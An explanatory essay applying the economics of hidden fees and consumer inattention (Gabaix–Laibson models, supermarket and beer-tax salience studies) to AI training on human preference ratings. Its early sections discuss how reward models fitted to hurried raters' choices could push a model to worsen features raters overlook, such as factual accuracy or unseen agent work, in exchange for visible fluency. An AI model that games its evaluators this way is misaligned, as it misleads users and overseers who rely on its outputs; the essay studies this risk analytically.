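# Shrouded attributes and AI systems trained on inattentive human judgement

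## What is a shrouded attribute, and how do human judgements train an AI system?

A shrouded attribute is a price or feature of a product that the seller hides even though revealing it would cost almost nothing. The economists Gabaix and Laibson (2005) defined the term in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, where they tried to explain why hidden costs persist in competitive markets. The same economics may apply to AI systems, because developers train them partly on the choices of people who compare their outputs, and those people also miss things.

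Printer ink is a convenient example of a shrouded attribute. According to Gabaix and Laibson, over the life of an inkjet printer, the cartridges cost ten times as much as the machine. A household that prints ten pages a day at ten cents a page spends $1,460 in four years, on top of a printer that may have cost $50. They cite the economist Robert Hall's finding that only 3 percent of printer owners said they knew the printing cost when they bought the printer. On Hewlett-Packard's website, visitors could find that cost only by following a long chain of links from the printer's page, and no other information about the printer took more clicks to reach.

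*Reflections on the wonder and woes of a new inkjet printer*, a Financial Times column by Guthrie (2005), describes a customer paying £50 for a printer and then £52 for a couple of cartridges. The business model was already public. In 1997 the Los Angeles Times reported, in *The Battle Lines Have Been Sprayed*, that manufacturers sold some printers at little or no profit and relied on refills, which cost $20 to $35 each and which a typical owner bought three or four times a year. But buyers did not know what refills would cost for the particular printer they were considering.

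An attribute is shrouded if the firm hides it and could cheaply reveal it. Fees, penalties, accessories and options can all qualify. Gabaix and Laibson distinguish avoidable add-ons, such as hotel room service, from unavoidable surcharges. They concede that Hall's 3 percent does not establish shrouding by itself, since people may not know a price simply because it is hard to find out. The buried web page is better evidence of shrouding, because the company could have added a link to the printing cost for almost nothing.

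### Overlooked features and attention weights

Much of what people miss was not hidden by anyone. An overlooked feature is any feature that gets too little weight in a person's judgement, whether or not anyone hid it. This term is broader than "shrouded attribute" and safer to use for AI systems, because calling a flaw in a chatbot's answer "shrouded" assumes that something hid it.

Whether people overlook a feature depends a good deal on its salience, or how strongly it draws attention. A feature can be salient because of how it is displayed, like a price in large type, or because it contrasts with the alternatives, like a price that is in small type but twice as high as the one next to it.

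*Behavioral inattention* (Gabaix, 2019), a survey of research on the subject, uses the letter m for the share of a feature's true value that enters a person's judgement. At m = 0 the person ignores the feature, and at m = 1 the person counts it in full. Suppose a hotel advertises a room at $80 and collects another $20 from the average guest for parking, telephone calls and room service, so the stay costs $100. A traveller with m = 0 for the extras compares hotels as if the stay cost $80. At m = 0.44, the average across the studies in the survey, the stay seems to cost $88.80. That average is only a rough guide to other cases, because it pools quite different settings and people pay more attention when more is at stake.

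With several features, each has its own true value v (negative for a cost) and its own weight:

true value = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

judged value = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

The second line simplifies by treating a feature the person gives no thought to as worth zero, whereas a buyer who never checks the price of ink probably does not believe that ink is free. Gabaix's fuller version therefore includes a default value d, which comes to mind without thinking, and the feature contributes mv + (1 − m)d to the judgement. The default shifts the whole judgement up or down, but in both versions a one-unit change in the true value moves the judgement by only m units, and this muted response is what matters for what follows.

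Weights can also be above 1. In *Rules of Thumb and Attention Elasticities*, Morrison and Taubinsky (2019) set out to learn what fraction of shoppers give a sales tax more than its full weight. The problem with hidden costs comes from weights near 0.

A low weight can arise in quite different ways:

- **The feature is not displayed.** The hotel's web page gives the room rate and leaves out the parking fee.
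- **The feature is displayed but ignored.** The fee stands beside the room rate, and the traveller does not think about parking until she arrives with a car.
- **The feature is noticed but undervalued.** The traveller reads the price of a telephone call and expects to make one call, then makes five.

Gabaix and Laibson consider all of these. Their main model hides the price of the add-on. In one variant, every customer can see every price but some never think about the add-on. In another, customers underestimate how much they will use it, as optimistic credit card holders do. The main results change little across these cases, so a firm can profit from inattention without knowing which kind it faces. How best to help customers, however, depends on the kind. Printing the fee on the page helps a traveller who could not have seen it, but not one who overlooked a visible fee. A traveller who misjudges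 her own habits needs a forecast of her bill more than a price list.

A measured weight also isn't enough to tell which of these is at work, or how many people are affected. An average of 0.44 could mean that everyone counts 44 percent of a cost, or that 44 percent of people count all of it and the rest count none.

### How raters' choices train a model

A language model is a program that continues a text, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of writing, but after this stage it is still a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this first stage of training, produces George W. Bush's name and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts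 about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, produces Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is one part of that further training. It exists because people often cannot write down what they want from an answer but can recognise the better of two. Lambert describes the basic method in three steps, beginning with a model that can already follow a user's questions.

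Next, developers collect human preferences. A rater, a person whose judgement developers use to train or rank the system, reads a request and two outputs, and picks one. Developers then fit a reward model to many such choices. This second model takes a request and an output and returns a single number, the score.

A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

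P(rater picks A) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The log odds of choosing A over B equal A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, A has an even chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives A a 73 percent chance, a lead of 2 gives 88 percent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Only the differences matter, so adding ten to every score wouldn't change any prediction.

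To fit the formula, the developers start from the raters' choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable. If raters preferred A to B in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best fit for that pair would put A about one point ahead. Some versions also allow ties. *RENEW* (2026), which applies the method to learned simulations of an environment, records a rater's verdict of "equally good" as 0.5, halfway between a win and a loss. In practice, few pairs of outputs get anything like a hundred votes, so the reward model has to generalise from the pairs that raters did compare. This also lets it score outputs that no rater has read.

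In the last step, the language model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's internal numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats many times without human involvement. Lambert describes the reward as "at best a proxy objective". Developers usually restrain the process, for instance with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

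RLHF is no longer the only method used in later training. Lambert also lists fine-tuning on worked examples of instructions and answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the result. Preference training is used mostly for style and for tastes that are hard to quantify. Some developers use direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that this method still assumes the same link between people's choices and differences in reward, so it inherits the raters' oversights.

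Xing writes that raters have limited time, context and mental bandwidth, so they attend to what is easy to check: fluency, length, format and confidence. Xing supports this premise with other people's research and does not measure it in the raters who train chatbots. It is still plausible. Checking one date in a long answer may take longer than reading the answer, and a rater with a queue of comparisons has little reason to check the fifth date as carefully as the first. Longer outputs also have more places where an error can go unnoticed.

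Researchers use the term partial observability for cases where a rater sees only part of what an AI system did. Suppose a user asks a system to repair a program. The system opens files, runs commands, changes code in several places and then writes a summary. A rater who compares two such summaries may see none of the work behind them. Her attention weight on the unseen work is zero however conscientious she is, just as even the most careful traveller cannot weigh a parking fee that is not on the hotel's website. More time would help a hurried rater find a wrong date, but it would not help her judge unseen work unless the developer also showed her the files.

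### The question for training

The attention weights and the Bradley–Terry formula are easy to combine. If raters choose by judged value and the reward model reproduces their choices faithfully, the score tracks judged value, which can differ from true value. Assuming faithful reproduction is generous, since learned rewards have distortions of their own.

A rater might judge answers on two features, clarity and accuracy in the details, giving clarity a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 0.2. Suppose a revision adds one unit of clarity to an answer and removes three units of accuracy. The answer's true value, with both features weighted at 1, falls by two units, but its judged value rises by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If these units are also the units of the score, the formula gives the revised answer about a 60 percent chance of winning the comparison. A rater who gave accuracy its full weight would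 choose the revised answer about 12 percent of the time.

So a rater can prefer the worse of two outputs while being careless about only a few things. Training will not necessarily lead to revisions of this sort. As clarity improves, the accuracy of the details might stay the same. It might also improve, if whatever makes an answer clear also tends to make it correct, or it might get worse in exchange for gains that raters do notice. The question is whether training on raters' choices will make a feature worse if they give it too little weight.

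The question does not assume any intention to deceive. An optimizer here is anything that selects for a higher score, such as a firm raising its profit or a training process raising predicted approval. Some firms know what they are hiding, but a firm can also hide a fee unintentionally. Suppose a hotel manager tests two versions of a booking page and keeps the one that sells more rooms. If the version that omits the parking fee wins, the fee disappears from the page, though the manager may never have thought about parking. The training algorithm in RLHF likewise computes which adjustments to the model would raise the score, and it can do so without any record of what the raters missed.

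## Why do competing firms hide costs they could cheaply reveal?

Economists had good reasons to think hiding a price would be unprofitable in a competitive market. Customers could take a seller's silence as a bad sign, and rivals could tell them what the seller was leaving out.

The argument that buyers can infer a hidden price from a firm's silence goes back to a 1981 paper by Paul Milgrom, which Gabaix and Laibson take as their benchmark. Suppose five hotels have the same room rate, charge $0, $5, $10, $15 and $20 for extras, and publish none of these figures. A guest who knows the five figures, but not which hotel charges which, expects to pay the average, $10. The hotels that charge $0 and $5 can attract her by publishing their prices. Once they do, the average among the silent hotels is $15, so the $10 hotel publishes as well. Guests now expect to pay $17.50 at either of the last two,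 so the $15 hotel publishes too. Only the $20 hotel is still silent, so guests can infer its price. Burying the price deep in its website doesn't help either, because guests can ask themselves why the hotel hid it.

Carl Shapiro argued in 1995, in a passage that Gabaix and Laibson quote, that manufacturers stand to gain by removing even the small amount of waste that arises when buyers are badly informed. He was writing about equipment and the supplies that people buy for it afterwards. If every manufacturer sells cheap machines and expensive supplies, customers waste effort on using fewer supplies. One manufacturer could move both prices towards cost, by raising the price of its machine and lowering the price of its supplies, and tell buyers that the total was no higher than elsewhere. It could then share the savings with its customers.

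### A model with two kinds of customer

Gabaix and Laibson accept Shapiro's point about waste but deny that a rival can always profit by removing it. In their model, firms sell a base good, such as a hotel room, and an add-on, such as parking. A share α of customers are sophisticated and always consider the add-on when they choose a seller. The remaining 1 − α are myopic and forget it unless someone draws their attention to it. The attention weight m is 1 for sophisticated customers and 0 for myopic ones.

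Events run in this order:

1. Each firm sets a price for the base good and a price for the add-on. It also decides whether to publish the add-on price, which costs nothing.
2. Customers choose a firm. A customer who expects an expensive add-on can also arrange to do without it, at a cost in effort of e. A hotel guest might bring her own phone or plan to arrive by taxi.
3. Customers see the add-on price, if they had not seen it before. Those who made no other arrangements buy the add-on.

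The add-on price has a ceiling, p̄, above which customers would leave, complain or find a last-minute way out, or the firm would run into legal limits. The ceiling is higher than e, so the add-on is worth avoiding at the highest price. When a firm publishes its add-on price, a fraction of the myopic customers notice. These customers then behave like sophisticated ones towards every firm, including those that published nothing.

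The central result, Proposition 1 in the paper, is a threshold. If

α < 1 − e/p̄

then hiding is an equilibrium, meaning that no firm can gain by departing from it alone. Every firm hides the add-on price and sets it at the ceiling. If α is above the threshold, there is an equilibrium in which every firm publishes an add-on price equal to e. (In the 2006 journal version, Gabaix and Laibson let α stand for the myopic share, so the condition for hiding there reads α > e/p̄.)

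The threshold comes from comparing two hotels with the same room rate. One hides its add-on price and charges p̄. Its sophisticated guests expect the highest price and avoid the add-on, so only the myopic guests buy it, and the hotel collects an average of (1 − α)p̄ per guest. The other hotel publishes its add-on price. Sophisticated guests will pay up to e, since avoiding the add-on costs them that much, so the hotel charges e and collects it from everyone.

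The two hotels are equally attractive to guests, because a myopic guest who has missed the published price compares only the room rates, and a guest who is thinking about the add-on faces the room rate plus e at either hotel. The hotel that collects more from the add-on is therefore more profitable. Hiding is more profitable when (1 − α)p̄ > e, which rearranges to the threshold. A hotel could also publish its price and still charge p̄, but that is worse than hiding, because some of its own myopic guests would learn to avoid the add-on.

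The cheaper it is to avoid the add-on, the easier it is for firms to keep hiding it. If the price ceiling is $20 and avoidance costs $10, hiding is an equilibrium as long as fewer than half of customers are sophisticated. If avoidance costs only $2, the threshold rises to 90 percent, because a firm that published its price could then charge no more than $2 for the add-on. It would give up a lot of income from myopic customers and gain very little in return.

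Competition also determines what happens to that income. Firms want customers who will later buy an expensive add-on, and they bid for them by cutting the price of the base good. With a base good that costs c to supply and an add-on that costs nothing, Gabaix and Laibson derive the price

p = c − (1 − α)p̄ + μ

where μ is the profit per customer, which falls to zero under perfect competition. The base good is then a loss leader, meaning a product that a firm sells below cost because it expects to make the money back elsewhere. Profit per customer is μ whether firms hide the add-on price or publish it. So in this model firms as a group earn nothing extra from hiding.

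### Why nobody switches to the honest hotel

Suppose a hotel spends $100 to supply a room and earns $20 from each guest who buys add-ons, which cost nothing to provide. A guest who plans ahead can avoid the add-ons with $10 worth of effort. The threshold is 1 − 10/20, or one half. In Gabaix and Laibson's version of this example, no guests are sophisticated, so the room sells for $80. Making 30 percent of guests sophisticated shows more clearly who subsidizes whom.

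Seventy percent of guests buy the add-ons, which gives the hotel an average of $14 per guest. Under perfect competition, the room therefore sells for $86. A sophisticated guest's total cost is $96, including $10 of effort, and a myopic guest pays $106. The hotel loses $14 on each sophisticated guest and makes $6 on each myopic one, so it loses $420 on 30 sophisticated guests, makes $420 on 70 myopic guests, and breaks even.

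Suppose a rival opens, with rooms at $100 and free add-ons. The myopic guests compare $100 with $86 and the sophisticated guests compare it with $96, so neither group switches.

The rival might then advertise, warning guests about the other hotel's charges. A myopic guest who takes in the warning learns that her stay costs $106, but also that she can avoid the add-ons and bring her cost down to $96. The rival's price is below $106 but above $96, so she still books the room at $86. The rival can't win her by matching the $96, for instance with a room at $86 and published add-ons at $10, because it would lose $4 on every guest.

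Teaching customers about hidden costs makes them less profitable, so no firm gains by doing it. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. In the example, the warning saves the guest $10, costs her hotel $20 in add-on income, and brings the rival no business. The hotel can't turn educated guests away, because they make the same bookings as everyone else.

In the model, sophisticated guests still make Milgrom's inference. They correctly assume that a hotel that doesn't disclose its add-on prices charges the maximum. But this doesn't push the hotel to disclose them, because these guests book the room anyway, knowing they can avoid the charge and collect the subsidy.

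A credit card offer from the mid-2000s shows the same pattern. Chase charged no interest on transferred balances, but the fine print allowed the bank to apply a customer's payments to that balance first, while her new purchases built up interest. A sophisticated customer could borrow for free by transferring a balance and never buying anything with the card. Explaining the scheme to Chase's customers would mostly have taught them to do the same.

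The waste that Shapiro described is real. Sophisticated guests each spend $10 of effort to avoid something that costs nothing to provide, so the average waste per guest is αe, or $3. The table shows this average for other shares of sophisticated guests.

| Sophisticated guests | Room rate | Add-on price | Cost to a sophisticated guest | Cost to a myopic guest | Wasted effort per guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
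| 0% | $80 | $20 | – | $100 | $0 |
| 30% | $86 | $20 | $96 | $106 | $3.00 |
| 45% | $89 | $20 | $99 | $109 | $4.50 |
| 60% | $90 | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

If all the guests are myopic, they pay what the stay costs to supply, because competition lowers the room rate by the full $20. When some guests are sophisticated, the myopic guests subsidise them, and each myopic guest loses more as the sophisticated share rises, until it passes one half. The transfer between customers probably matters more than the waste in this kind of market, as Gabaix and Laibson also suspect. When 30 percent of guests are sophisticated, a myopic guest bears $10 more than a sophisticated one, while the waste is $3.

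Proposition 1 establishes that hiding can last, but not that it must occur. If 30 percent of guests are sophisticated and publishing reaches more than about 29 percent of the myopic guests, there is a second equilibrium in which every hotel publishes. In that equilibrium, the other hotels have already taught so many guests that too few myopic ones remain to make hiding profitable. If publishing reaches a smaller share of myopic guests and costs even a little, hiding is the only symmetric equilibrium, meaning the only one where all hotels do the same thing.

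### Fees nobody can avoid, and fees people learn about

The curse of debiasing applies to charges that a customer can avoid. Gabaix and Laibson treat unavoidable surcharges separately, because firms will hide these even if few customers are inattentive. Suppose a hotel charges $100 with everything included. It could move $1 from the room rate to a compulsory fee. Guests who think about the fee are no worse off, and the others see a cheaper room. The hotel can repeat this until the fee reaches its ceiling of $20 and the room rate is $80. This is the only equilibrium as long as some guests miss the fee even when hotels publish it. Every guest pays $100, so none subsidises another, and none wastes effort trying to avoid the fee.

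Compulsory fees look harmless here only because every customer in the model has to buy a room somewhere. Someone who would have stayed at home at $100 might book at $80. Gabaix and Laibson raise this problem with printers, since a person who buys one for $50 without thinking about the ink might have been better off without it. Firms therefore have another reason to hide the full cost, because publishing it would drive some of their customers out of the market.

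Customers can also learn from experience. Suppose each customer has T occasions to buy the add-on, and a myopic customer buys it L times before she catches on. Gabaix and Laibson show that hiding is still an equilibrium if

α < 1 − (e/p̄)(T/L)

Suppose the hotel's figures of $10 and $20 apply on each of ten occasions. If a myopic customer catches on after eight purchases, the threshold falls from 50 percent to 37.5 percent. If she catches on after five, it falls to zero, and the result no longer guarantees that hiding will last. These calculations assume that firms set their prices and disclosure policies once and never change them.

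Gabaix and Laibson think hidden fees persist even though customers learn, because new customers arrive, old ones forget, and firms invent new fees. In their account, each fee has a life cycle in which firms hide it and set it high while it is new, and its price falls as customers learn about it. This is plausible, and some evidence on bank fees fits the learning part, but the life cycle is a conjecture that they add to the model and do not derive from it.

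The model does give a more definite prediction about which costs firms will hide. Gabaix and Laibson apply the same test to each feature separately, using what they call the debiasing ratio:

B = (1 − α)p̄/e

Firms can hide a feature's price in equilibrium when B is above 1. Suppose a hotel can charge up to $15 for parking, which 30 percent of guests foresee and can avoid with $5 of effort. B is then 0.7 × 15 / 5 = 2.1, so the hotel hides the fee. Suppose it can also charge up to $5 for telephone calls, which 90 percent of guests foresee and can avoid for $1. B is then 0.1 × 5 / 1 = 0.5, so the hotel publishes the price.

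Guests can also cut back on an add-on without giving it up. In that case, the numerator of the ratio is the subsidy from myopic customers to sophisticated ones, and the denominator is the value lost because a high price deters sophisticated customers from buying. Gabaix and Laibson suggest that researchers could estimate the ratio in different markets and check whether firms hide more where it is high. The test would be demanding because it requires separate estimates of how the two kinds of customer respond to the price.

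### Why bad products can be safer to sell

Hidden fees are often very profitable, but in the model so far, competition forces firms to return all of that money to customers. Firms can't do this with some products. If a bank paid people $70 to open an account, for example, many would take the money and never use the account. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017), in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, therefore assume that the price customers see cannot fall below a minimum. They also assume that customers cannot avoid the hidden charge, and that a single firm can reveal every firm's charges to everyone for free.

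Suppose an account costs a bank $50 to run, the bank can collect $120 in charges that customers don't foresee, and the visible fee can't go below zero. Competition pushes the visible fee down to zero, leaving a profit of $70 per account. If five banks share the market equally, each makes an average of $14 for every customer in the market.

One of them could reveal the charges and try to win everybody. But customers who learn the truth about all five banks will pay no more than an account is worth to them compared with their next best option. If that is $60, the bank that reveals can make at most $10 per customer, so it prefers to keep quiet and take its $14. Writing s for a firm's market share, f for the floor, a for the largest hidden charge, c for cost and w for what the product is worth to the customer over her alternative, the condition for silence is

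s(f + a − c) ≥ w − c

and it has to hold for every firm.

With ten banks instead of five, each makes $7 by hiding the charge and could make $10 by revealing it. A bank therefore reveals it, and competition drives the full price down to the account's $50 cost. So the number of competitors can matter a great deal here, whereas in the hotel market a transparent rival failed however many hotels there were. Sophisticated customers also make revealing more likely, because they see the hidden charge and refuse to pay it, which reduces the profit from hiding it. If half the customers of the five banks were sophisticated, each bank would make $7 by hiding the charge, and again a bank would reveal it.

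Now suppose the account is worth only $40 to customers, less than it costs to run. A bank that revealed its charges could not sell the account at a profit. The right-hand side of the condition is negative, so hiding the charges is an equilibrium however many banks compete. Sophisticated customers make no difference because they never open an account. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that firms can profit more reliably from a bad product than from a good one.

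Hidden charges can persist even when a better product is on the market. Sophisticated customers can switch to that product, so they no longer put pressure on the seller of the inferior one. The better product also removes the incentive to reveal the charges, because customers who learn about them switch to it, and competition has already pushed the profit on it down to zero.

Heidhues and colleagues apply this to mutual funds. They assume inexperienced investors notice the fee for joining a fund but overlook the annual management fee. American law effectively prevents funds from paying people to join, which creates the price floor. Funds whose managers pick stocks can then keep charging high management fees even though cheap index funds, which track the market, are available. The number of actively managed funds in the United States grew from 426 in 1975 to 7,223 in 2012, although many researchers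 think most of them earn investors less than index funds after fees.

Heidhues and colleagues also use hidden fees to infer product quality. If active funds were the better product, some small fund would gain by explaining management fees to investors and charging a little less. No fund does this, so they infer that active funds are probably inferior. This inference is safe only if educating investors is cheap. They call the assumption that one firm can educate everyone at no cost "unrealistically extreme", and where education is expensive, a fund might not explain fees even if its product were good.

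A firm with an advantage in the better product will reveal its rivals' charges if its profit margin on that product is larger than its share of the profits from deception. Vanguard, which sells mostly low-cost index funds, has spent decades explaining their advantages to investors. But its margins are thin, so it has little reason to pay to educate them. In 1999 it managed $442 billion and had an advertising budget of $8 million.

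### Inventing new charges

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2016), in *Exploitative Innovation*, compare a firm's reward for inventing a hidden charge with its reward for improving the product. In their model, one firm can innovate, and they vary how much of the idea its rivals can copy.

If visible prices stay above the price floor, as they think may happen with hotels and printers, improving a product and finding new hidden charges are equally profitable. Take a product that costs $100 to supply, with hidden charges of $50 and a visible price of $50. If one firm makes its product $20 more valuable and its rivals can copy only half of the improvement, it can charge $10 more than they do and keep that as profit. If it finds a way to collect another $20 in hidden charges and its rivals can copy only half of that, it can slightly undercut their visible price and still keep nearly $10. Either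 kind of innovation earns nothing if rivals can copy it in full.

The floor on the visible fee changes this. Suppose one of the five banks invents a charge that brings in another $10 per account, and the other four copy it immediately. Every bank keeps the extra $10 because the visible fee is already at zero and can't fall further. If the bank had instead made its accounts worth $10 more to customers, and the others had copied that, it would have gained nothing, because the same number of customers would be paying it the same charges.

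The improvement could even cost the bank money. With accounts worth $70 to customers, a bank that revealed the charges could make $20 per customer in the market, more than the $14 it makes by staying silent. Some bank would then reveal them, and all five would lose their profits. A new hidden charge has the opposite effect. With ten banks, staying silent wasn't profitable enough to last. If one of them found a way to raise the hidden charges from $120 to $160, it would want the other nine to copy it, because each bank would then make $11 by staying silent, against $10 by revealing the charges.

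Heidhues and colleagues think this helps explain why credit card companies kept devising contract terms that others could easily copy, while hotels have seemed less interested in, say, elaborate cancellation fees. They admit that other explanations are possible, and the comparison is informal. The mechanism is more persuasive, since it requires only a price that cannot fall further and a charge that customers don't see.

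### When competition brings costs into the open

All of these models depend on customers who don't think about the hidden cost. Not knowing the figure isn't enough, because a guest who wonders about the parking fee can assume the worst. The theory doesn't establish how many customers overlook the cost or whether they still do after a warning, which are empirical questions.

The curse of debiasing also depends on educated customers being able to collect the subsidy. If hotels could recognise sophisticated guests and charge them the full $100 for a room, the rival with free add-ons would be a better deal for those guests. AI training has no obvious counterpart to a customer who collects a subsidy, so this part of the economics doesn't directly apply to it.

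Other conditions can make firms more or less likely to reveal prices. Gabaix and Laibson assume that a customer who learns about one hotel's fees becomes alert to the fees at every hotel. In practice, she might think only about the fees at the hotel that mentioned them, which would make that hotel look more expensive than its rivals. But customers also want different things, so a hotel with good parking has a reason to advertise it to people who drive, and this will reveal some prices.

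Outsiders can also teach customers about hidden costs. Magazines such as *Consumer Reports* have no add-on income to protect, but they may be short of money, and commercial advisers have their own interests. Gabaix and Laibson mention personal finance magazines, which tend to recommend active investing, which gives readers a reason to buy the next issue. Teaching only some customers can also increase the total waste, as the step from 30 to 45 percent in the hotel table shows. Heidhues and colleagues cite studies by Ko and by Kosfeld and Schüwer that reach the same conclusion within this framework.

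A legal limit on a hidden charge can work when teaching customers about it does not. If 30 percent of guests are sophisticated, a $12 cap on the hotel's add-ons would reduce the income from hiding them to $8.40 per guest. That is less than the $10 a hotel could collect openly, so hotels would start publishing their add-on prices. For the five banks, a cap that lowered the hidden charges from $120 to $110 would save each customer the full $10, because competition would keep the visible fee at zero. A $90 cap would make hiding the charges less profitable than disclosing them and bring the full price down to $50. However, a regulator has to know which charges customers are overlooking, and Gabaix and Laibson are wary of price caps because caps can do unintended harm.

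Firms need no such pressure to reveal a benefit that customers overlook. Heidhues and colleagues consider an add-on that customers don't know about but would gladly pay for if they did. Knowing about it makes the product more attractive to them, so a firm can reveal the add-on, charge slightly less than its rivals and take their customers. Hiding the add-on is therefore never an equilibrium, however few firms there are.

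## How strongly do people react to taxes they are not shown?

The economic effects of hidden prices depend on how many buyers overlook them. This is hard to measure with hotel fees or printer ink, because firms that hide a fee may differ in other ways from firms that don't, and customers who discover the fee may also change their opinion of the firm.

American sales tax avoids most of these difficulties. Shops usually leave it off the shelf price and add it at the register. The government sets the rate, which doesn't depend on the brand, and regular customers have paid the tax many times. A researcher can print the tax on shelf labels without changing what anybody pays. Shoppers who already count the tax learn nothing from the label and should buy the same things as before. If sales fall, some shoppers had been leaving the tax out.

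### The supermarket experiment

In *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) tried this in early 2006 at a supermarket in Northern California, where the sales tax was 7.375 percent. The chain's managers expected the labels to reduce sales, so they allowed only three weeks and ruled out the best-selling product groups. The economists chose about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants. They wanted fairly expensive impulse purchases, whose sales respond strongly to price, so that an effect would be easier to detect.

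The researchers attached a second tag below each price tag, showing the pretax price and the total with sales tax. They repeated the pretax price in the store's own typeface so that shoppers wouldn't think it had gone up. They had already tried the tags on a class of students, who looked at a photograph of the shelves and wrote down the total bill for two products. With the ordinary tags, 18 percent of the students came within 25 cents of the total including tax, compared with 75 percent with the new tags.

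In the store, weekly sales of the tagged products fell by an average of 1.30 units per category (lipsticks, for example, or roll-on deodorants), while sales of untagged toiletries in the same aisles, such as toothpaste, rose by 0.84 units. Sales of the tagged products thus fell by 2.14 units relative to the untagged ones, with a standard error of 0.64. Chetty and colleagues made the same comparison in two similar stores in nearby cities, where they had changed no tags, and found a difference of only 0.06 units. Combining the two comparisons gives a fall of 2.20 units from a base of 29, or 7.6 percent.

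If the tags did not cause the fall, something else must have depressed sales of these products, in this store, in these weeks. Chetty and colleagues found no unusual movement in sales in the three weeks before the experiment or the three weeks after. They also repeated the analysis 4,725 times, pretending each time that the experiment had taken place with some other combination of store, weeks and products. About 7 percent of these imaginary experiments showed as large a fall in the quantity sold, and 4 percent showed as large a fall in revenue. This is weaker evidence against chance than the standard statistical test gives (a probability below 1 percent), but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

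The tags might have reduced sales for some reason other than the tax. For example, 750 new labels could have discouraged people from shopping in the aisle, and Chetty and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out from the experiment.

The managers were right to worry about revenue, because the experiment cost the store about $300 of the $3,900 it would have taken on these products. Chetty and colleagues estimate that labelling every taxable product would cost such a store $600,000 a year. This assumes the effect would be the same for every product and ignores what would happen if every retailer did it. So a shop has a reason not to display a charge even when it doesn't set the charge and passes the money on to the government.

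### Turning a fall in sales into an attention weight

Calculating the attention weight m from the fall in sales also requires knowing how shoppers react to a price they can see. Chetty and colleagues estimated from ordinary price changes that sales of a category fall by 1.59 percent when its prices rise by 1 percent, which is a price elasticity of 1.59.

If no shopper had been thinking about the tax, the new tags would have had the same effect as a visible price rise of 7.375 percent, and sales would have fallen by 1.59 × 7.375, or 11.7 percent. If every shopper had already counted the tax in full, sales would not have changed. The actual fall was 7.6 percent, about 65 percent of the way from no change to the largest possible fall. Shoppers had therefore been counting the other 35 percent of the tax:

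m = 1 − (fall in sales when the tax becomes visible) / (fall in sales from an equal price rise)

m = 1 − 7.6 / 11.7 = 0.35

With a weight of 0.35, a 10 percent sales tax deters shoppers as much as a 3.5 percent increase in the shelf price.

Chetty and colleagues don't give a margin of error for the weight, but their other figures imply a wide one. If the price elasticity is exactly right and the standard error is about 0.64 units, as in the within-store comparison, the 95 percent interval for the weight runs from roughly 0 to 0.7. The elasticity is also uncertain. Earlier research on similar products at the same chain put it between 1 and 1.5, and an elasticity of 1 would make the weight zero. A version of the analysis that uses percentage changes in sales gives a fall of 10.1 percent and a weight of about 0.14. The experiment is good evidence that shoppers underweight the tax, but it doesn't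 establish that the weight is 0.35.

The same calculation would work for any overlooked feature, as long as researchers can make it visible and measure how people respond when they see it.

### Two taxes on beer

The weight can also come from comparing a visible tax with a less visible one:

m = (response to the less visible tax) / (response to an equal visible tax)

Most American states tax alcohol twice. They charge wholesalers an excise tax, which is included in the shelf price, and they add sales tax at the register. If drinkers cared only about the total price, equal increases in the two taxes would reduce drinking equally.

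Chetty and colleagues compared the effects of excise and sales taxes using annual beer consumption by state from 1970 to 2003. States changed their excise taxes 131 times and their sales taxes 153 times, and the two kinds of change were almost uncorrelated. In the simplest analysis, an excise increase that added 1 percent to the price of beer reduced consumption by 0.87 percent, whereas an equal sales tax increase reduced it by 0.20 percent. A gap this large would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time.

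States sometimes raise sales taxes in recessions, when people buy less beer anyway, so the figure of 0.20 probably overstates the response to the tax. Adjusting for the business cycle reduces the figure and lowers the probability of a chance result to 1 percent. Changes in drinking laws and regional trends don't explain the gap either.

Sales tax also applies to some of the things people might buy instead of beer. It covers about 40 percent of consumer spending, so a sales tax increase that adds 1 percent to taxed prices makes beer only about 0.6 percent more expensive relative to everything else. Chetty and colleagues therefore multiply the sales tax response by 5/3. Across all versions of their analysis, the average response is 0.84 for the excise tax and 0.03 for the sales tax, which becomes 0.05 after the adjustment. The weight is then 0.05 / 0.84, or 0.06.

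This estimate is no more exact than the one from the supermarket. The largest estimated sales tax response, 0.20, becomes 0.33 after the adjustment, and dividing it by 0.87 gives a weight of 0.38. But any weight in this range is far below 1, and the objection about new shelf labels doesn't apply to the beer figures. Because the two studies have different weaknesses, they are more convincing together than either is alone.

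### Ignorance or inattention?

Chetty and colleagues questioned 91 customers entering the supermarket where they had run the experiment, to test whether shoppers might ignore a tax because they don't know about it. Three quarters of them gave the sales tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the most common answer was the exact rate, 7.375 percent. Asked which of eight products were taxable, the typical customer got seven right. Many of the mistakes involved Coca-Cola, which California taxed, and cookies, which it didn't.

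These shoppers knew about the tax when asked. Many remarked as they filled in the form that they didn't think about taxes while shopping. The retailer seems to have assumed this, since it set most pretax prices just below a whole dollar even though the tax often took the total above it. For example, a product marked $3.99 came to $4.28 with tax.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. If the tags had taught shoppers that toiletries are taxable, sales of the untagged toiletries nearby should have fallen too, but they didn't change significantly. Sales of the tagged products recovered once the tags came down, which suggests that customers hadn't learned anything lasting, though different people may have been shopping by then. For beer, people still responded differently to the two taxes three years after a change, which is more than enough time to notice a new rate.

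Experience does not always cure inattention, which matters for the models of hidden fees. Years of paying sales tax had taught shoppers the rate, but they did not take it into account at the shelf except while a reminder was in view.

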